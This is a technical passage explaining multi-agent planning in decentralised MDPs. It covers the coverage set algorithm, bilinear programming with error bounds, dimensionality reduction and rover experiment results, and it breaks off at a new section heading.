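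1. Build augmented MDPs. An augmented MDP is one agent's own MDP with the expected joint rewards, given the other agent's policy, added to its local rewards.
2. Find one agent's optimal coverage set, which contains the policies that are optimal in at least one of these augmented MDPs.
3. For each policy in the set, compute the other agent's best response, and return the pair with the highest global value.

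### Adding the joint reward to one agent's MDP

Take two agents and a joint reward structure with m constraints. To plan for agent 1, the planner needs only m numbers about agent 2, namely the probabilities that it brings about its events:

xₖ = P(Eₖ² | π₂), for k = 1 … m

These numbers form a point x. The *parameter space* is the cube of all such points, with every coordinate between 0 and 1. Different policies can give the same point. In the two-rover example, "shared only if fast" and "shared only if slow" both give x = 0.5, so rover 1 has no reason to treat them differently.

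Describing agent 2 by events keeps the number of dimensions small. Petrik and Zilberstein consider a rover problem with six sites, 15 units of time and two actions. Using one coordinate for each combination of site, time and action would give 180 dimensions. If five sites are shared, using one event per shared site, regardless of when it is visited, gives five dimensions.

For a given x, the augmented MDP has the same states, actions and transitions as agent 1's own MDP. Only the reward for a primitive event e changes:

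R′(e) = R₁(e) + Σₖ xₖ · cₖ, over the constraints k whose event Eₖ¹ contains e

The value of a policy in the augmented MDP turns out to be its local value plus the expected joint reward. To see this, write Pₜ(e | π₁) for the probability that e happens at step t. The value is the sum of every reward times its probability:

Σₜ Σₑ Pₜ(e | π₁) · R′(e) = Σₜ Σₑ Pₜ(e | π₁) · R₁(e) + Σₖ xₖ · cₖ · Σₜ Σ Pₜ(e | π₁), with the last sum over e in Eₖ¹

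The first term on the right is the local value V(π₁). In the second, the inner sums add up the probabilities of all the ways in which event Eₖ¹ can occur. Because the event is proper, they add up to P(Eₖ¹ | π₁). Writing Vˣ(π₁) for the augmented value, we get

Vˣ(π₁) = V(π₁) + Σₖ cₖ · P(Eₖ¹ | π₁) · xₖ

When x comes from an actual policy π₂, the sum on the right is exactly the joint part of the global value, so

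GV(π₁, π₂) = Vˣ(π₁) + V(π₂)

Becker and colleagues describe this as a way of assigning credit. The joint reward belongs to the team, but the planner credits all of it to agent 1. It could equally credit it all to agent 2, but crediting it to both would count it twice. If both rovers always visit the shared site, rover 1's augmented value is 2 + 8 = 10 and rover 2's local value is 2, for the correct total of 12.

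### An optimal plan is a pair of best responses

The last equation implies that in an optimal joint policy (π₁, π₂), each agent's policy is a best response to the other's, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium. If some other policy π′₁ had a higher augmented value than π₁ at the point x that π₂ produces, switching to π′₁ would raise the first term of the global value and leave V(π₂) unchanged. The new pair would then be better than an optimal one, which is impossible. The same argument works for agent 2.

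A pair of mutual best responses is not always optimal. The two rovers have three such pairs, and only one is optimal. A planner that alternates between the agents, improving one policy at a time, may settle on any of the three. The coverage set algorithm avoids this by building a set of policies for one agent that includes a best response to each policy the other agent might follow.

### Policies as lines and planes

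The parameter space contains infinitely many points, each with its own augmented MDP. The planner does not need to solve them all, because an agent has finitely many policies and one policy is usually optimal over a whole region of the space.

Vˣ(π₁) is linear in x. With a single constraint, each policy gives a straight line. Its height at x = 0 is the policy's local value, and its slope is c times the probability of the agent's event. With two constraints, each policy gives a plane above a square, and with m constraints, a hyperplane above an m-dimensional cube.

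At each point of the space, the best response is the policy whose line or plane is highest. Together, the highest pieces form the *upper surface*, which is piecewise linear and convex, like a bowl made of flat panels. Each panel belongs to one policy. In the second stage, the planner must find all the panels.

The set may include policies that are optimal only at points no policy of agent 2 can produce. Excluding them would require enumerating agent 2's policies to find the points it can produce, and the algorithm is meant to avoid that enumeration. The extra policies add computation time but do not affect the solution, because the last stage compares only pairs of actual policies.

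*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), which credits the term "coverage set" to Becker and colleagues, distinguishes two sets that their definition conflates. The first contains every policy that is optimal for at least one point. The second, which the survey calls a coverage set, needs only one optimal policy for each point, so it can be smaller when policies tie. The smaller set is enough to find an optimal plan.

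The survey also shows that when values are linear in this way, choosing at random between policies does not increase the value a rover can achieve. If a rover tosses a coin to choose between two policies, its line lies between the lines for those policies, so it is never above both.

### Why it is enough to check the corners

If a policy π is optimal at two points of the parameter space, it is also optimal everywhere on the line segment between them. This is because the value of any other policy minus the value of π is linear along the segment and at most zero at both ends, so it cannot be positive between them.

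The result extends to regions of any dimension: a policy that is optimal at all the corners of a region is optimal throughout it. If π is optimal at every corner of a polygon, it is optimal along the edges, since each edge is a segment between two corners. It is also optimal inside the polygon, since any interior point lies on a segment between two points on the edges. The same argument extends the result from polygons to solid bodies, and then to higher dimensions.

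The planner can therefore search as follows:

1. Solve the augmented MDP at every corner of the parameter space, and record the plane of each policy found.
2. Find the points where the known planes meet one another, or meet the boundary of the space, along the current upper surface.
3. Solve the augmented MDP at each of these points. If the best policy there has a value above the current surface, add its plane.
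4. Repeat the last two steps until every corner of the surface has been checked and no new plane appears.

When the algorithm ends, the known planes divide the space into regions, each with one plane on top. The planner has solved the MDP at every corner of each region and found nothing better than that region's top plane. The plane is therefore optimal across the whole region, and the surface is complete.

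Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek (2015), in *Computing CCSs for Faster Multi-objective Coordination*, trace the idea to Cheng's linear support algorithm of 1988, which searches the corners of a similar surface for POMDPs, where a single agent sees its state only partly. Planners rarely use Cheng's algorithm for POMDPs because its running time is exponential in the number of states. In a transition-independent Dec-MDP, the dimensions are instead constraints between the agents, and there may be only a few. Becker and colleagues also point out that finding the best policy at one point of the parameter space means solving an ordinary MDP, which takes little computation, whereas there is no efficient way to find the best action for a single belief about the state in a POMDP.

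### The two rovers again

The example has one constraint, so the parameter space is the interval from 0 to 1, and x is the probability that rover 2 visits the shared site. A visit by rover 1 earns an expected joint reward of 8x. The planner starts at the two ends of the interval:

| x | 8x | After a fast drive: shared or private? | After a slow drive: shared or private? | Policy found | Its line |
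|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 or 5 | 0 or 5 | Always private | 5 |
| 1 | 8 | 12 or 5 | 8 or 5 | Always shared | 2 + 8x |
| 0.375 | 3 | 7 or 5 | 3 or 5 | Shared only if fast | 4.5 + 4x |
| 0.125 | 1 | 5 or 5 | 1 or 5 | Nothing new | |
| 0.625 | 5 | 9 or 5 | 5 or 5 | Nothing new | |

The lines 5 and 2 + 8x cross at x = 0.375, where both have the value 5. Solving the augmented MDP there gives the policy "shared only if fast", with a value of 6. This policy's line crosses the other two at x = 0.125 and x = 0.625. At both points, the best value equals the highest value among the policies already found, so the search ends.

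Rover 1's best response is to stay private when x is below 0.125, visit the shared site only after a fast drive when x is between 0.125 and 0.625, and always visit it when x is above 0.625. The planner never returns the fourth policy, "shared only if slow", because its value, 2.5 + 4x, is not the highest at any x.

In the last stage the planner takes each of the three policies as rover 1's choice and computes rover 2's best response:

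| Rover 1's policy | x for rover 2 | Rover 2's best response | Global value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always private | 0 | Always private | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Shared only if fast | 0.5 | Shared only if fast | 4.5 + 6.5 = 11 |
| Always shared | 1 | Always shared | 2 + 10 = 12 |

The planner returns the third pair. It has solved eight small MDPs, five for the coverage set and three for the responses. This saves little over evaluating all sixteen pairs of policies, but the number of pairs grows exponentially with the number of local states, while the work per MDP does not.

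The ranges of x show how far rover 2's chance of visiting the shared site can move before rover 1 should change its policy. If the chance is 0.5, for example, it can fall to 0.125 or rise to 0.625. Becker and colleagues suggest that agents could use these margins to decide when information is worth sending.

### Why the algorithm stops, and why its answer is optimal

The coverage set algorithm always terminates. The search for the coverage set continues only while each round adds a new policy, and an agent has finitely many policies, so the number of rounds is finite. Each round checks a finite number of points, and the last stage goes through a finite list once.

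To show that the algorithm finds an optimal joint policy, let (π*₁, π*₂) be any optimal joint policy and x* the point that π*₂ produces. The coverage set contains a policy π₁ that is optimal at x*, so its augmented value there is at least that of π*₁. The pair (π₁, π*₂) is therefore also optimal. In the last stage, the planner pairs each policy in the coverage set with a best response and returns the best pair. The best response to π₁ is at least as good as π*₂, so the returned pair is optimal.

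Becker and colleagues give a slightly different argument, that the last stage produces every pair of mutual best responses and so must include the optimal pair. The last stage may miss some of these pairs when several policies tie and the planner keeps only one, so they set ties aside in the 2003 proof. The argument above holds even with ties, because it requires only one optimal policy at each point.

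### How the work grows

Solving an augmented MDP takes polynomial time, and so does finding the point where a given group of planes meets, but the number of points can become too large to handle.

Becker and colleagues illustrate this with two constraints and six policies in the coverage set. Each policy has a plane, and any three of the six planes meet at a point, which gives 20 points. Pairs of planes meet above the four edges of the square parameter space at another 60 points, and the four corners bring the total to 84. Only the 14 that lie on the upper surface within the square matter. Their 2004 program computes the intersections one at a time and discards any that fall outside the parameter space or below a known plane, without solving an MDP at those points.

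In general, it takes m + 1 planes to fix a point when there are m constraints. The number of intersections is therefore of the order of

|OCS|^(m+1) / (m+1)!

where |OCS| is the size of the optimal coverage set. For a fixed number of constraints this is polynomial in the size of the set, but it is exponential in the number of constraints. With 230 policies, the formula gives about 2 million intersections for two constraints, 117 million for three and 5.4 billion for four. Petrik and Zilberstein note that in experiments, too, the number grows exponentially. The planner must also store the whole set of candidate policies, and Dibangoye and colleagues count the memory this takes among the algorithm's main costs.

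This growth is consistent with the NP-hardness of the problem. With three observations and three actions per agent, the team decision problem used in the hardness proof becomes a Dec-MDP with up to 81 constraints, and an 81-dimensional cube has 2⁸¹ corners even before the planner computes any intersections. The algorithm is practical for teams with large individual problems and few links between them.

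The size of the coverage set also depends on how much the joint rewards matter. In the two-rover example, the expected joint reward for a visit ranges from 0 to c, and rover 1's best response changes when that reward passes 1 and again when it passes 5. The coverage set therefore has one policy when c = 0.5, two when c = 4, and three when c = 8. Raising c widens the range, which can add policies but never remove them, and in this example it adds none once c is above 5. Becker and colleagues found that most of the policies were in the middle of the range, where a shared task is worth about as much as the alternatives. The agent's choice is easier when the shared task is worth much more or much less.

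For the same reason, redundant and complementary tasks can be equally hard. Suppose each agent receives r for a shared task and the team loses 0.5r if both do it. The task is then worth between 0.5r and r to one agent, depending on the other's plans. If each agent instead receives 0.5r and the team gains 0.5r when both do it, the range is the same. The two problems therefore have identical coverage sets, even though their optimal joint policies differ.

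### More than two agents

Becker and colleagues' extension to n agents leaves the search for a coverage set almost unchanged, because agent 1 can treat all the others as one agent. Its coordinate for constraint k becomes the probability that all the other agents in the constraint bring about their events, which is the product of their separate probabilities. If two partners succeed with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, the coordinate is 0.3. Each coordinate still lies between 0 and 1, and the search space has one dimension for each constraint that involves agent 1, regardless of the size of the team or the number of constraints among the other agents.

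With two agents, only one needs a coverage set, but with more, at most one agent in each constraint can go without one. Becker and colleagues represent the problem as a graph, with a vertex for each agent and an edge between any two agents who share a constraint. The agents given coverage sets must form a vertex cover, which means that every edge touches at least one of them.

Their example has five agents and three constraints. One constraint links agents 1, 2 and 4, another links 3 and 5, and the third links 2 and 3. It is enough to compute coverage sets for agents 1, 2 and 5, because agents 3 and 4 share no constraint. Once the policies of 1, 2 and 5 are fixed, agents 3 and 4 can each solve an augmented MDP independently.

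The last stage is now a search through combinations of policies. If the three coverage sets contain 50 policies each, there are 125,000 combinations, but the planner can use the graph to reduce this number. Once agent 2's policy is fixed, agent 1's policy affects only agent 4's response, and agent 5's policy affects only agent 3's, so the planner can choose the policies for agents 1 and 5 separately. That leaves 50 × (50 + 50) = 5,000 cases.

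Problems of this form are called distributed constraint optimisation problems, or DCOPs. Each agent controls one variable, and the aim is to maximise a sum of functions that each depend on a few of the variables. Here an agent's variable is its policy, chosen from its coverage set, and the functions are the local values and the joint rewards. DCOP solvers already existed in 2004, and the agents can run them by exchanging messages during planning, before they lose contact. Becker and colleagues did not test this stage. They expected it to require more computation than finding the coverage sets in large teams, since the coverage sets depend on the number of constraints per agent and not on the size of the team.

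Choosing the best group of agents is difficult. The smallest group may include an agent with many constraints, whose coverage set could take longer to compute than several easier ones combined. Becker and colleagues think it more promising to choose agents that each have few constraints. This is only a guide, because the size of a coverage set is hard to predict. Alternatively, they suggest that all the agents compute their sets in parallel until enough have finished.

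### The rover experiments

The first tests, in the 2003 paper, used 4,208 random problems. Each problem had two rovers, each with 15 hours and six sites, two of which they shared. Each rover had 90 local states, about 70 of them reachable. A rover could choose to collect or skip in each reachable state, so it had at least 2⁷⁰ policies, or about 10²¹. The average coverage set had 13.3 policies, excluding sets of 76 or more, which Becker and colleagues classed as hard.

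About 7% of the rovers' individual MDPs were hard in this sense, and 11% were trivial because one policy was optimal whatever the other rover did. The planner needs a coverage set for only one rover, so a problem is only as hard as the easier of its two MDPs. Fewer than 1% of the problems were hard, and about 21% were trivial.

For the 2004 paper, Becker and colleagues generated 200 problems with ten units of time and five sites, which gave 250 world states and 50 local states per rover. The rovers passed the sites in a fixed order and chose at each one whether to collect data or skip it. Collecting took an uncertain amount of time, and on average a rover collected data at about half its sites. A second visit to a shared site was worth half as much as the first. Becker and colleagues tried to solve every problem with two, three and four shared sites, and stopped whenever the coverage set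 grew beyond 600 policies.

| Constraints | Problems solved | Mean size of the coverage set | MDPs solved to prove the set complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 59 | 282 |
| 3 | 79% | 217 | 6,549 |
| 4 | 76% | 230 | 52,468 |

With four constraints, the fastest problem took about 1.5 seconds on a 2.8 GHz Pentium 4 and had 23 policies in its coverage set. The slowest took about four hours and had 597 policies.

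The mean sizes cover only the solved problems. The cut-off removed about a fifth of the problems with three constraints and a quarter of those with four, all of which had more than 600 policies, so the true averages for these rows are higher. The small increase from 217 to 230 is therefore weak evidence of how the sets grow. However, trying every policy would not have solved any of the four-constraint problems in the time available.

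### Stopping early

The algorithm can also run as an anytime algorithm. Whenever the planner finds a new policy for agent 1, it immediately computes agent 2's best response and keeps the best pair of policies found so far.

In the 2004 experiments, the first pair found was worth more than 90% of the optimum in nearly every problem. A complete run on the four-constraint problems took 18 million intersections on average. After 1,000 intersections, the planner had found an optimal pair in 88% of these problems and a pair within 1% of the optimum in the rest.

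Nearly all of the remaining work goes into proving that the coverage set is complete. Each policy in the set takes one MDP solution to find, so the four-constraint problems took an average of 230 solutions to find the policies and 52,468 to confirm that there were no others. The ratio of confirming to finding was therefore about 230 to 1, compared with about 5 to 1 for two constraints. The planner also finds most of the policies early in the run. A policy that is optimal over a large region is likely to be found at one of the first points the planner checks, and in random problems it is also more likely to belong to the optimal pair.

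A user who stops the algorithm early knows exactly what the current plan is worth, but not how much better an undiscovered plan might be. If the planner for the two rovers stops after solving the ends of the interval, x = 0 and x = 1, it has found "always private" and "always shared". The better of the two policy pairs is worth 12, which is optimal. If the joint reward is 6 instead of 8, the same two points give the same two policies, but both pairs are worth 10. The optimum is then 10.5, with both rovers visiting the shared site only after a fast drive, a policy that the planner would have found at the next crossing.

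The percentages in the anytime results have the same limitation. Becker and colleagues could compute them only after the algorithm had finished and found the optimum, so the percentages cover only the problems it solved and leave out the hardest quarter. Petrik and Zilberstein write that the quality of a solution is "only known in hindsight". Judging a solution earlier would require an upper bound on the optimum, which the algorithm does not provide. Roijers and colleagues obtain one for multi-objective problems by calculating how much improvement is still possible at each unchecked corner, and Petrik and Zilberstein's bilinear method provides one for teams of agents.

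## Bilinear programming and bounds on the error

In *Anytime Coordination Using Separable Bilinear Programs*, Petrik and Zilberstein (2007) obtained their upper bound for two agents by restating the planning problem as a bilinear program, an optimisation problem whose objective multiplies one set of variables by another. They developed the method further in their longer paper, first published in 2009. The method searches the same kind of space as the coverage set algorithm, but updates the bound after every step.

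### Policies as flows

The *occupancy measure* of a policy gives the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each local state. If the local state includes the time, an agent can be in each state at most once, so the expected number is simply the probability that the agent reaches the state and takes the action there. Let x(s, a) be this probability for agent 1 and y(s, a) the same for agent 2. (The event probability that the previous section called x will be p here.)

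An agent can leave a state only if it has entered it. For every local state s′ in which the mission is not yet over, this gives a *flow equation*:

Σₐ x(s′, a) − Σₛ Σₐ P₁(s′ | s, a) · x(s, a) = α₁(s′)

The first sum is the probability of leaving s′, the second is the probability of entering it from another state, and α₁(s′) is the probability of starting there. Every policy satisfies these equations, and every non-negative solution comes from a policy. In the policy recovered from a solution, the agent in state s takes action a with probability x(s, a) / Σ x(s, a′), where the sum runs over all actions a′. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) notes that any action will do in a state with zero occupancy.

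In the two-rover example, the equations require the probabilities of the two actions after a fast drive to sum to 0.5, and likewise after a slow drive. That leaves two free numbers per rover, u = x(fast, shared) and v = x(slow, shared), each between 0 and 0.5. The possible occupancy measures form a square whose four corners correspond to the rover's four policies. The local value is 5 − u − 5v, because choosing the shared site over the private one reduces the local reward by 1 after a fast drive and by 5 after a slow one.

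The team's objective is now

r₁·x + r₂·y + xᵀRy

The vectors r₁ and r₂ list the local rewards. R is a matrix with one row for each of agent 1's state-action pairs and one column for each of agent 2's, and its entries are the joint rewards. Written out, the last term is the sum of x(i) · R(i, j) · y(j) over all i and j. The product x(i) · y(j) is the probability that both things happen during the mission, which is correct because the agents' histories are independent. For the two rovers the objective becomes

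GV = 10 − u₁ − 5v₁ − u₂ − 5v₂ + 8 · (u₁ + v₁) · (u₂ + v₂)

### Why the optimum is at the corners

If agent 2's policy is fixed, y is constant and the objective is linear in x, with coefficients r₁ + Ry. Maximising it under the flow equations is a linear program, which solvers handle efficiently. Solving this program is another way to solve agent 1's augmented MDP.

When both x and y can vary, the objective is no longer linear, and it can dip between two good solutions. The rovers earn 10 if both stay private and 12 if both always go to the shared site. Halfway between these solutions, each rover tosses its own coin to choose between the two policies, and the team earns only 3.5 + 3.5 + 8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 9. A method that moves uphill in small steps from the first solution would therefore never reach the second.

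There is always an optimum in which both x and y are corners of their feasible sets. Fixing y\* in any optimal pair (x\*, y\*) makes the objective linear in x. A linear function on a bounded set with flat sides reaches its maximum at a corner, so the planner can replace x\* with a corner x′ without losing value. It can then hold x′ fixed and replace y\* with a corner in the same way.

Corners correspond to deterministic policies. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions in some state with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. Its occupancy measure is a weighted average of those of two other policies, one that always takes the first action there and one that always takes the second. A corner is never an average of other points in the set, so a policy at a corner does not randomise in any state it reaches. Corners also provide short certificates, which Petrik and Zilberstein use in *A Successive Approximation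 Algorithm for Coordination Problems* to show that the problem is in NP.

### The successive approximation algorithm

The algorithm works with agent 1's *best-response function*,

g(y) = the maximum of r₁·x + xᵀRy over all occupancy measures x

The function g(y) is the height of the convex upper surface that the coverage set algorithm constructs. Convexity gives an upper bound at points the planner has not examined. If y is a weighted average of solved points y₁, y₂, …, then g(y) is at most the same weighted average of g(y₁), g(y₂), …. In one dimension, g lies on or below the straight line joining its values at any two solved points, everywhere between them. The policies found so far give a lower bound, since agent 1 could use any of them at y.

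With n dimensions, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Enclose agent 2's possible points in a simplex, a shape with n + 1 corners (an interval for n = 1, a triangle for n = 2). Solve agent 1's augmented MDP at each corner.
2. Find the point in the simplex where the gap between the upper and lower bounds is largest. The upper bound is a flat surface through the values at the corners, and the lower bound is the highest of the planes belonging to the corners' policies, so a small linear program can find this point.
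3. Solve the augmented MDP at that point, called the pivot. Divide the simplex into n + 1 smaller ones, each with the pivot in place of one of the old corners.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the simplex with the largest gap, until every gap is below a chosen tolerance ε.
5. Compute agent 2's best response to each policy found for agent 1, and return the best pair.

The returned pair of policies is within ε of the optimum because, at the point produced by agent 2's optimal policy, one of the policies found for agent 1 is within ε of the best response. The last step can only improve on the combination of these two policies. The user can also stop at any time and use the largest remaining gap as a bound on the error, which Petrik and Zilberstein call the online error bound.

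The pivots lie where planes meet, like the points that the coverage set algorithm examines. The coverage set algorithm has to check every intersection on the surface, but the bilinear programming algorithm chooses only the point where the error could be greatest, and it may finish without computing the whole surface.

The basic version tries to approximate g well everywhere, which is more than it needs to find the best pair. If the planner already has a pair worth h, it can ignore any region where the upper bound on the global value is below h. Petrik and Zilberstein tested three ways of narrowing the search. One admits only pivots that some policy of agent 2 can produce. Another uses the flat upper bound to discard points that cannot reach h. The third is a cutting plane. The points where no response reaches h form a convex set, and the method finds where the boundary of this set crosses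 the edges of the simplex and cuts off a piece there. This removes more of the region but takes more computation.

### Two solves for the two rovers

In the example, only the probability p that rover 2 visits the shared site matters to rover 1, so the simplex is the interval from 0 to 1. The planner solves rover 1's augmented MDP at both ends. The best policy is "always private", worth 5, at p = 0 and "always shared", worth 10, at p = 1. Rover 1's best-response value is convex in p, so it is at most 5 + 5p between these points.

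To bound the global value, the planner adds the highest local value rover 2 can achieve if it visits the shared site with probability p. Rover 2 achieves this by using its fast drives for these visits first, so the value is 5 − p for p ≤ 0.5 and 7 − 5p for p > 0.5.

| p | Upper bound for rover 1, 5 + 5p | Highest local value of rover 2 | Upper bound on the global value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
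| 0.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 12 |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 12 |

The bound changes linearly between these rows, so no joint policy is worth more than 12. "Always shared" for both rovers is worth exactly 12, so the search can stop. It has solved two MDPs for rover 1, whereas the coverage set algorithm needed five. It has also solved three for rover 2, two to find best responses and one to find the maximum of the bound. Counting both rovers, the search solved five MDPs and the coverage set algorithm solved eight.

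The early stop depends on considering rover 2 as well as rover 1. With rover 1's bounds alone, the largest gap is at p = 0.375, where the upper bound is 6.875 and the best known policy is worth 5. The basic version uses only these bounds, so it would guarantee only that the plan is within 1.875 of the optimum, and would go on to solve a third MDP.

When the joint reward is 6, these two points give only plans worth 10. The upper bound is 11, at p = 0.5, so the best plan could be worth up to 1 more. Solving rover 1's MDP at p = 0.5 gives a plan worth 10.5 and lowers the upper bound to the same value, so the search can stop. The coverage set algorithm would need to solve the MDP two more times to complete its set.

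The example simplifies the published algorithm in one respect. Rover 2's highest local value is concave in p, so adding it to the convex function g can produce a function that is neither convex nor concave, and the straight-line bound would fail. To avoid this, the table bounds g first and adds rover 2's value afterwards. Petrik and Zilberstein instead make agent 2's local value an extra coordinate, which restores convexity but adds one dimension to the search.

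### How many points a guarantee requires

Petrik and Zilberstein also derive an *offline* bound, which a planner can compute before solving anything. It rests on the fact that g cannot change quickly between nearby points if the joint rewards are small. Suppose the planner solves agent 1's MDP on a regular grid with k points in each of n dimensions. With x and y scaled to have length at most 1, the error is at most ε if

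k ≥ ‖R‖₂ · √n / ε

where ‖R‖₂ is the largest factor by which the matrix R can stretch a vector. The grid has kⁿ points in all. For ‖R‖₂ = 1 and ε = 0.1, two dimensions require 225 points, but five require about 6.4 million.

The formula does not depend on the agents' transition probabilities, local rewards or number of local states. A rover with a million local states needs no more grid points than one with fifty, although each point takes longer to solve. The number of dimensions matters far more. The bound describes the worst case, and the algorithm needs many fewer points because it uses earlier results to choose each one.

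### Removing dimensions that do not matter

Becker and colleagues defined events by hand to keep the number of dimensions small. Petrik and Zilberstein's procedure does this automatically by looking for directions in which y can change without affecting the joint reward.

The procedure computes the eigenvectors of RᵀR, in practice with a standard matrix routine called singular value decomposition. An eigenvector with eigenvalue zero is a direction that R maps to zero, so moving y along it has no effect on xᵀRy, whatever agent 1 does. The planner drops these directions and can also drop those with small eigenvalues. If every dropped eigenvalue is at most λ, the optimal value changes by at most √λ.

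For the two rovers, R contains an 8 wherever both rovers choose the shared site and a 0 elsewhere. RᵀR then has a single non-zero eigenvalue, and its eigenvector gives equal weight to y(fast, shared) and y(slow, shared). The one remaining coordinate is proportional to their sum, which is the event probability p. In the rover problem with five shared sites, the procedure likewise reduces the 180 state-action dimensions to the five event probabilities. The local value adds a sixth coordinate.

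The √λ bound can be much too pessimistic, because it allows for every vector of length up to 1, and the actual occupancy measures may fill only a small part of that region. The procedure also ignores the flow equations. For example, if a joint reward depends only on agent 1, R still appears to have a dimension for agent 2, even though the entries of y always add up to the same total. Petrik and Zilberstein describe a correction that first removes from R whatever the flow equations determine.

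Allen, Petrik and Zilberstein (2008), in *Interaction Structure and Dimensionality in Decentralized Problem Solving*, call the number of remaining dimensions the problem's *essential dimensionality*. They prove that it is at most the number of agent 2's primitive events that appear in the joint reward structure. It is also at most the number of constraints, because each constraint adds a rank-one matrix to R. The number of shared tasks therefore limits how hard the interaction can be, however large the agents' own problems are.

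Their worked example has two delivery agents, two types of goods (a and b) and two customers. The first customer pays the team an extra 2 for receiving two items, and another 2 if the items are of different types. The joint reward depends on what each agent delivers to that customer:

| | Agent 2 delivers a | Agent 2 delivers b |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 delivers a** | 2 | 4 |
| **Agent 1 delivers b** | 4 | 2 |

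Deliveries to the second customer earn no joint reward, so the reduction removes them and leaves two dimensions. One is proportional to the sum of agent 2's probabilities of delivering a and b to the first customer, and the other to their difference. Allen and colleagues then convert the reduced problem back into a list of constraints for the coverage set algorithm to use. The original list had four constraints, one for each cell of the table, and the new list has three. The new constraints are harder to interpret because an event is now a weighted combination of deliveries.

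This conversion can increase the number of constraints, although Allen and colleagues state that it never does. Suppose each agent may do task 1 or task 2, and the team earns 1 for every combination except both doing task 2. Two constraints can express this. One rewards agent 1's task 1 together with either task of agent 2, and the other rewards agent 1's task 2 together with agent 2's task 1. The reduction gives two directions, one weighting agent 2's tasks by about 0.85 and 0.53 and the other by about 0.53 and −0.85. In each direction, the reward differs between agent 1's two tasks, so the new list has four constraints. The proof matches every value in the reduced matrix with an original constraint, but it can match several values with the same constraint. The number of dimensions, which determines how much computation the bilinear method needs, still cannot exceed the original number of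 constraints.

The savings on benchmark problems were substantial. In a problem where two devices share a communication channel, three dimensions were enough for any buffer size. The decentralised tiger problem is a standard test in which two agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors. In that problem, the number of events fell from 108 to 20, with a loss of at most 2% of the reward.

### Comparison with the coverage set algorithm

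Petrik and Zilberstein tested the method on random rover problems with six sites and 15 units of time. Each experiment took between four and six units on average, and two experiments at a shared site earned the team an extra half of the local reward. The main tests had five shared sites, which the coverage set algorithm could not handle in a reasonable time. The only comparison is therefore with Becker and colleagues' published results for four shared sites:

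| | Coverage set algorithm (2004) | Bilinear method (2009) |
|---|---|---|
| Sites and units of time | 5 and 10 | 6 and 15 |
| Problems solved optimally | 76% of 200 | all 200 |
| Time per problem | about 1.5 seconds to 4 hours | less than 1 second on average |
| Processor | 2.8 GHz Pentium 4 | 1.6 GHz Core 2 Duo |

Petrik and Zilberstein describe the new method as about 10,000 times faster on average. That figure appears to compare the coverage set algorithm's longest run, about 14,400 seconds, with the new method's average. The true ratio of averages is unknown. Some of the older algorithm's runs took only a second or two, which would lower the ratio, but the hardest quarter never finished, which would raise it. The two experiments also used different random problems and different computers. Even so, the bilinear method solved every problem in a setting where the older algorithm failed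 on one in four.

Like the coverage set algorithm, the bilinear method spends most of its time proving a plan optimal, but it can bound how far its current plan is from optimal while it runs. In earlier tests with two to five shared sites, the planner could guarantee about 99% of the optimal value on average after 100 pivots without discarding any regions. When it did discard regions, it solved most problems to optimality within 30 pivots.

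With five shared sites, the algorithm finished only when it discarded regions. Neither the basic version nor the one that only required feasible pivots closed the gap within 200 pivots. The cutting plane needed the fewest pivots, but each took longer to compute, and the simpler test based on the flat upper bound was faster overall. Petrik and Zilberstein also tried starting from a good plan, found by ten runs of a method that improves one agent's policy at a time. This made no significant difference, because the corners of the first simplex already gave a nearly optimal plan.

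### Long-run averages and mixed-integer programs

Some teams work on tasks that have no final step. Petrik and Zilberstein, in *Average-Reward Decentralized Markov Decision Processes*, study two devices that share a channel and keep their messages in separate buffers. If both send at once, the messages collide and are lost, and if a device waits too long, its buffer overflows. Neither device can see the other's buffer. The aim is to maximise the average reward per step over unlimited time.

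The problem remains bilinear. The variables x and y now give the proportion of time each device spends on each state-action pair, and the flow equations require each device to enter and leave every state equally often. If there are no local rewards, the objective is xᵀRy. The same argument about corners shows that some deterministic policy is optimal among those that use only the current local state. Finding such a policy is again NP-complete.

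The formula holds only if the two processes settle down over time instead of repeating in a fixed cycle. Suppose each device alternates strictly between sending and waiting. Each sends half the time, so the formula predicts collisions in a quarter of all steps. But they collide in half the steps if they start in phase, and never if they start out of phase. Petrik and Zilberstein exclude such cycles and leave open how much memory an optimal policy might need.

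They solved this problem with a *mixed-integer linear program*, in which the objective and all the conditions are linear but some variables must be 0 or 1. In every pair of mutual best responses, for each state and action, either the agent never takes that action there or the action is as good as any alternative. The program uses a 0-1 variable to record which holds. When these conditions are met, the team's reward equals one of the program's other variables, which can therefore replace the product xᵀRy in the objective. A standard solver can then search these pairs for the best one. With ten buffer states per device, this took four to eight seconds in 2007. For buffers of eight and five states, the optimal rule was for one device to send from its fourth state upwards and the other from its third.

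The approach did much worse on the rover problems. CPLEX, a leading commercial solver, failed to solve any of them within 30 minutes, even with only two shared sites. The program has a 0-1 variable for every state and action of both rovers, however little they interact, and the solver could not exploit the small number of links. Mostafa and Lesser (2012) later proposed a more compact mixed-integer program for agents that interact through only a few events, including events that change another agent's transitions. It groups action sequences that have the same effect on the other agent.

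Recent work applies the same tools to related problems. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *On Exact Dual and Mixed-Integer Reformulations for Finite Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, plan for a single agent whose reward for each transition comes from a separate optimisation problem, such as choosing which goods to offer. Their objective also multiplies occupancy measures by other decision variables. They replace each product with a new variable and four linear inequalities, known as a McCormick linearisation, which is exact when one of the two factors must be 0 or 1. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) uses occupancy measures in games where each player has an independent process, must learn its own transition probabilities and pursues its own reward.

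When both factors can take any value in a range, the McCormick inequalities give only a bound on their product. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) uses them this way for a single agent that plans for the worst case among many possible transition probabilities. They would also give a quick upper bound on a team's value. For the two rovers, they limit the product of the event probabilities to the smaller of the two, which gives a bound of 13 on the global value. If the planner applies them separately to each product of state-action probabilities, the bound falls to the exact optimum of 12, but in the larger rover problem this would involve up to 180 × 180 = 32,400 products instead of five.

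### Why two agents

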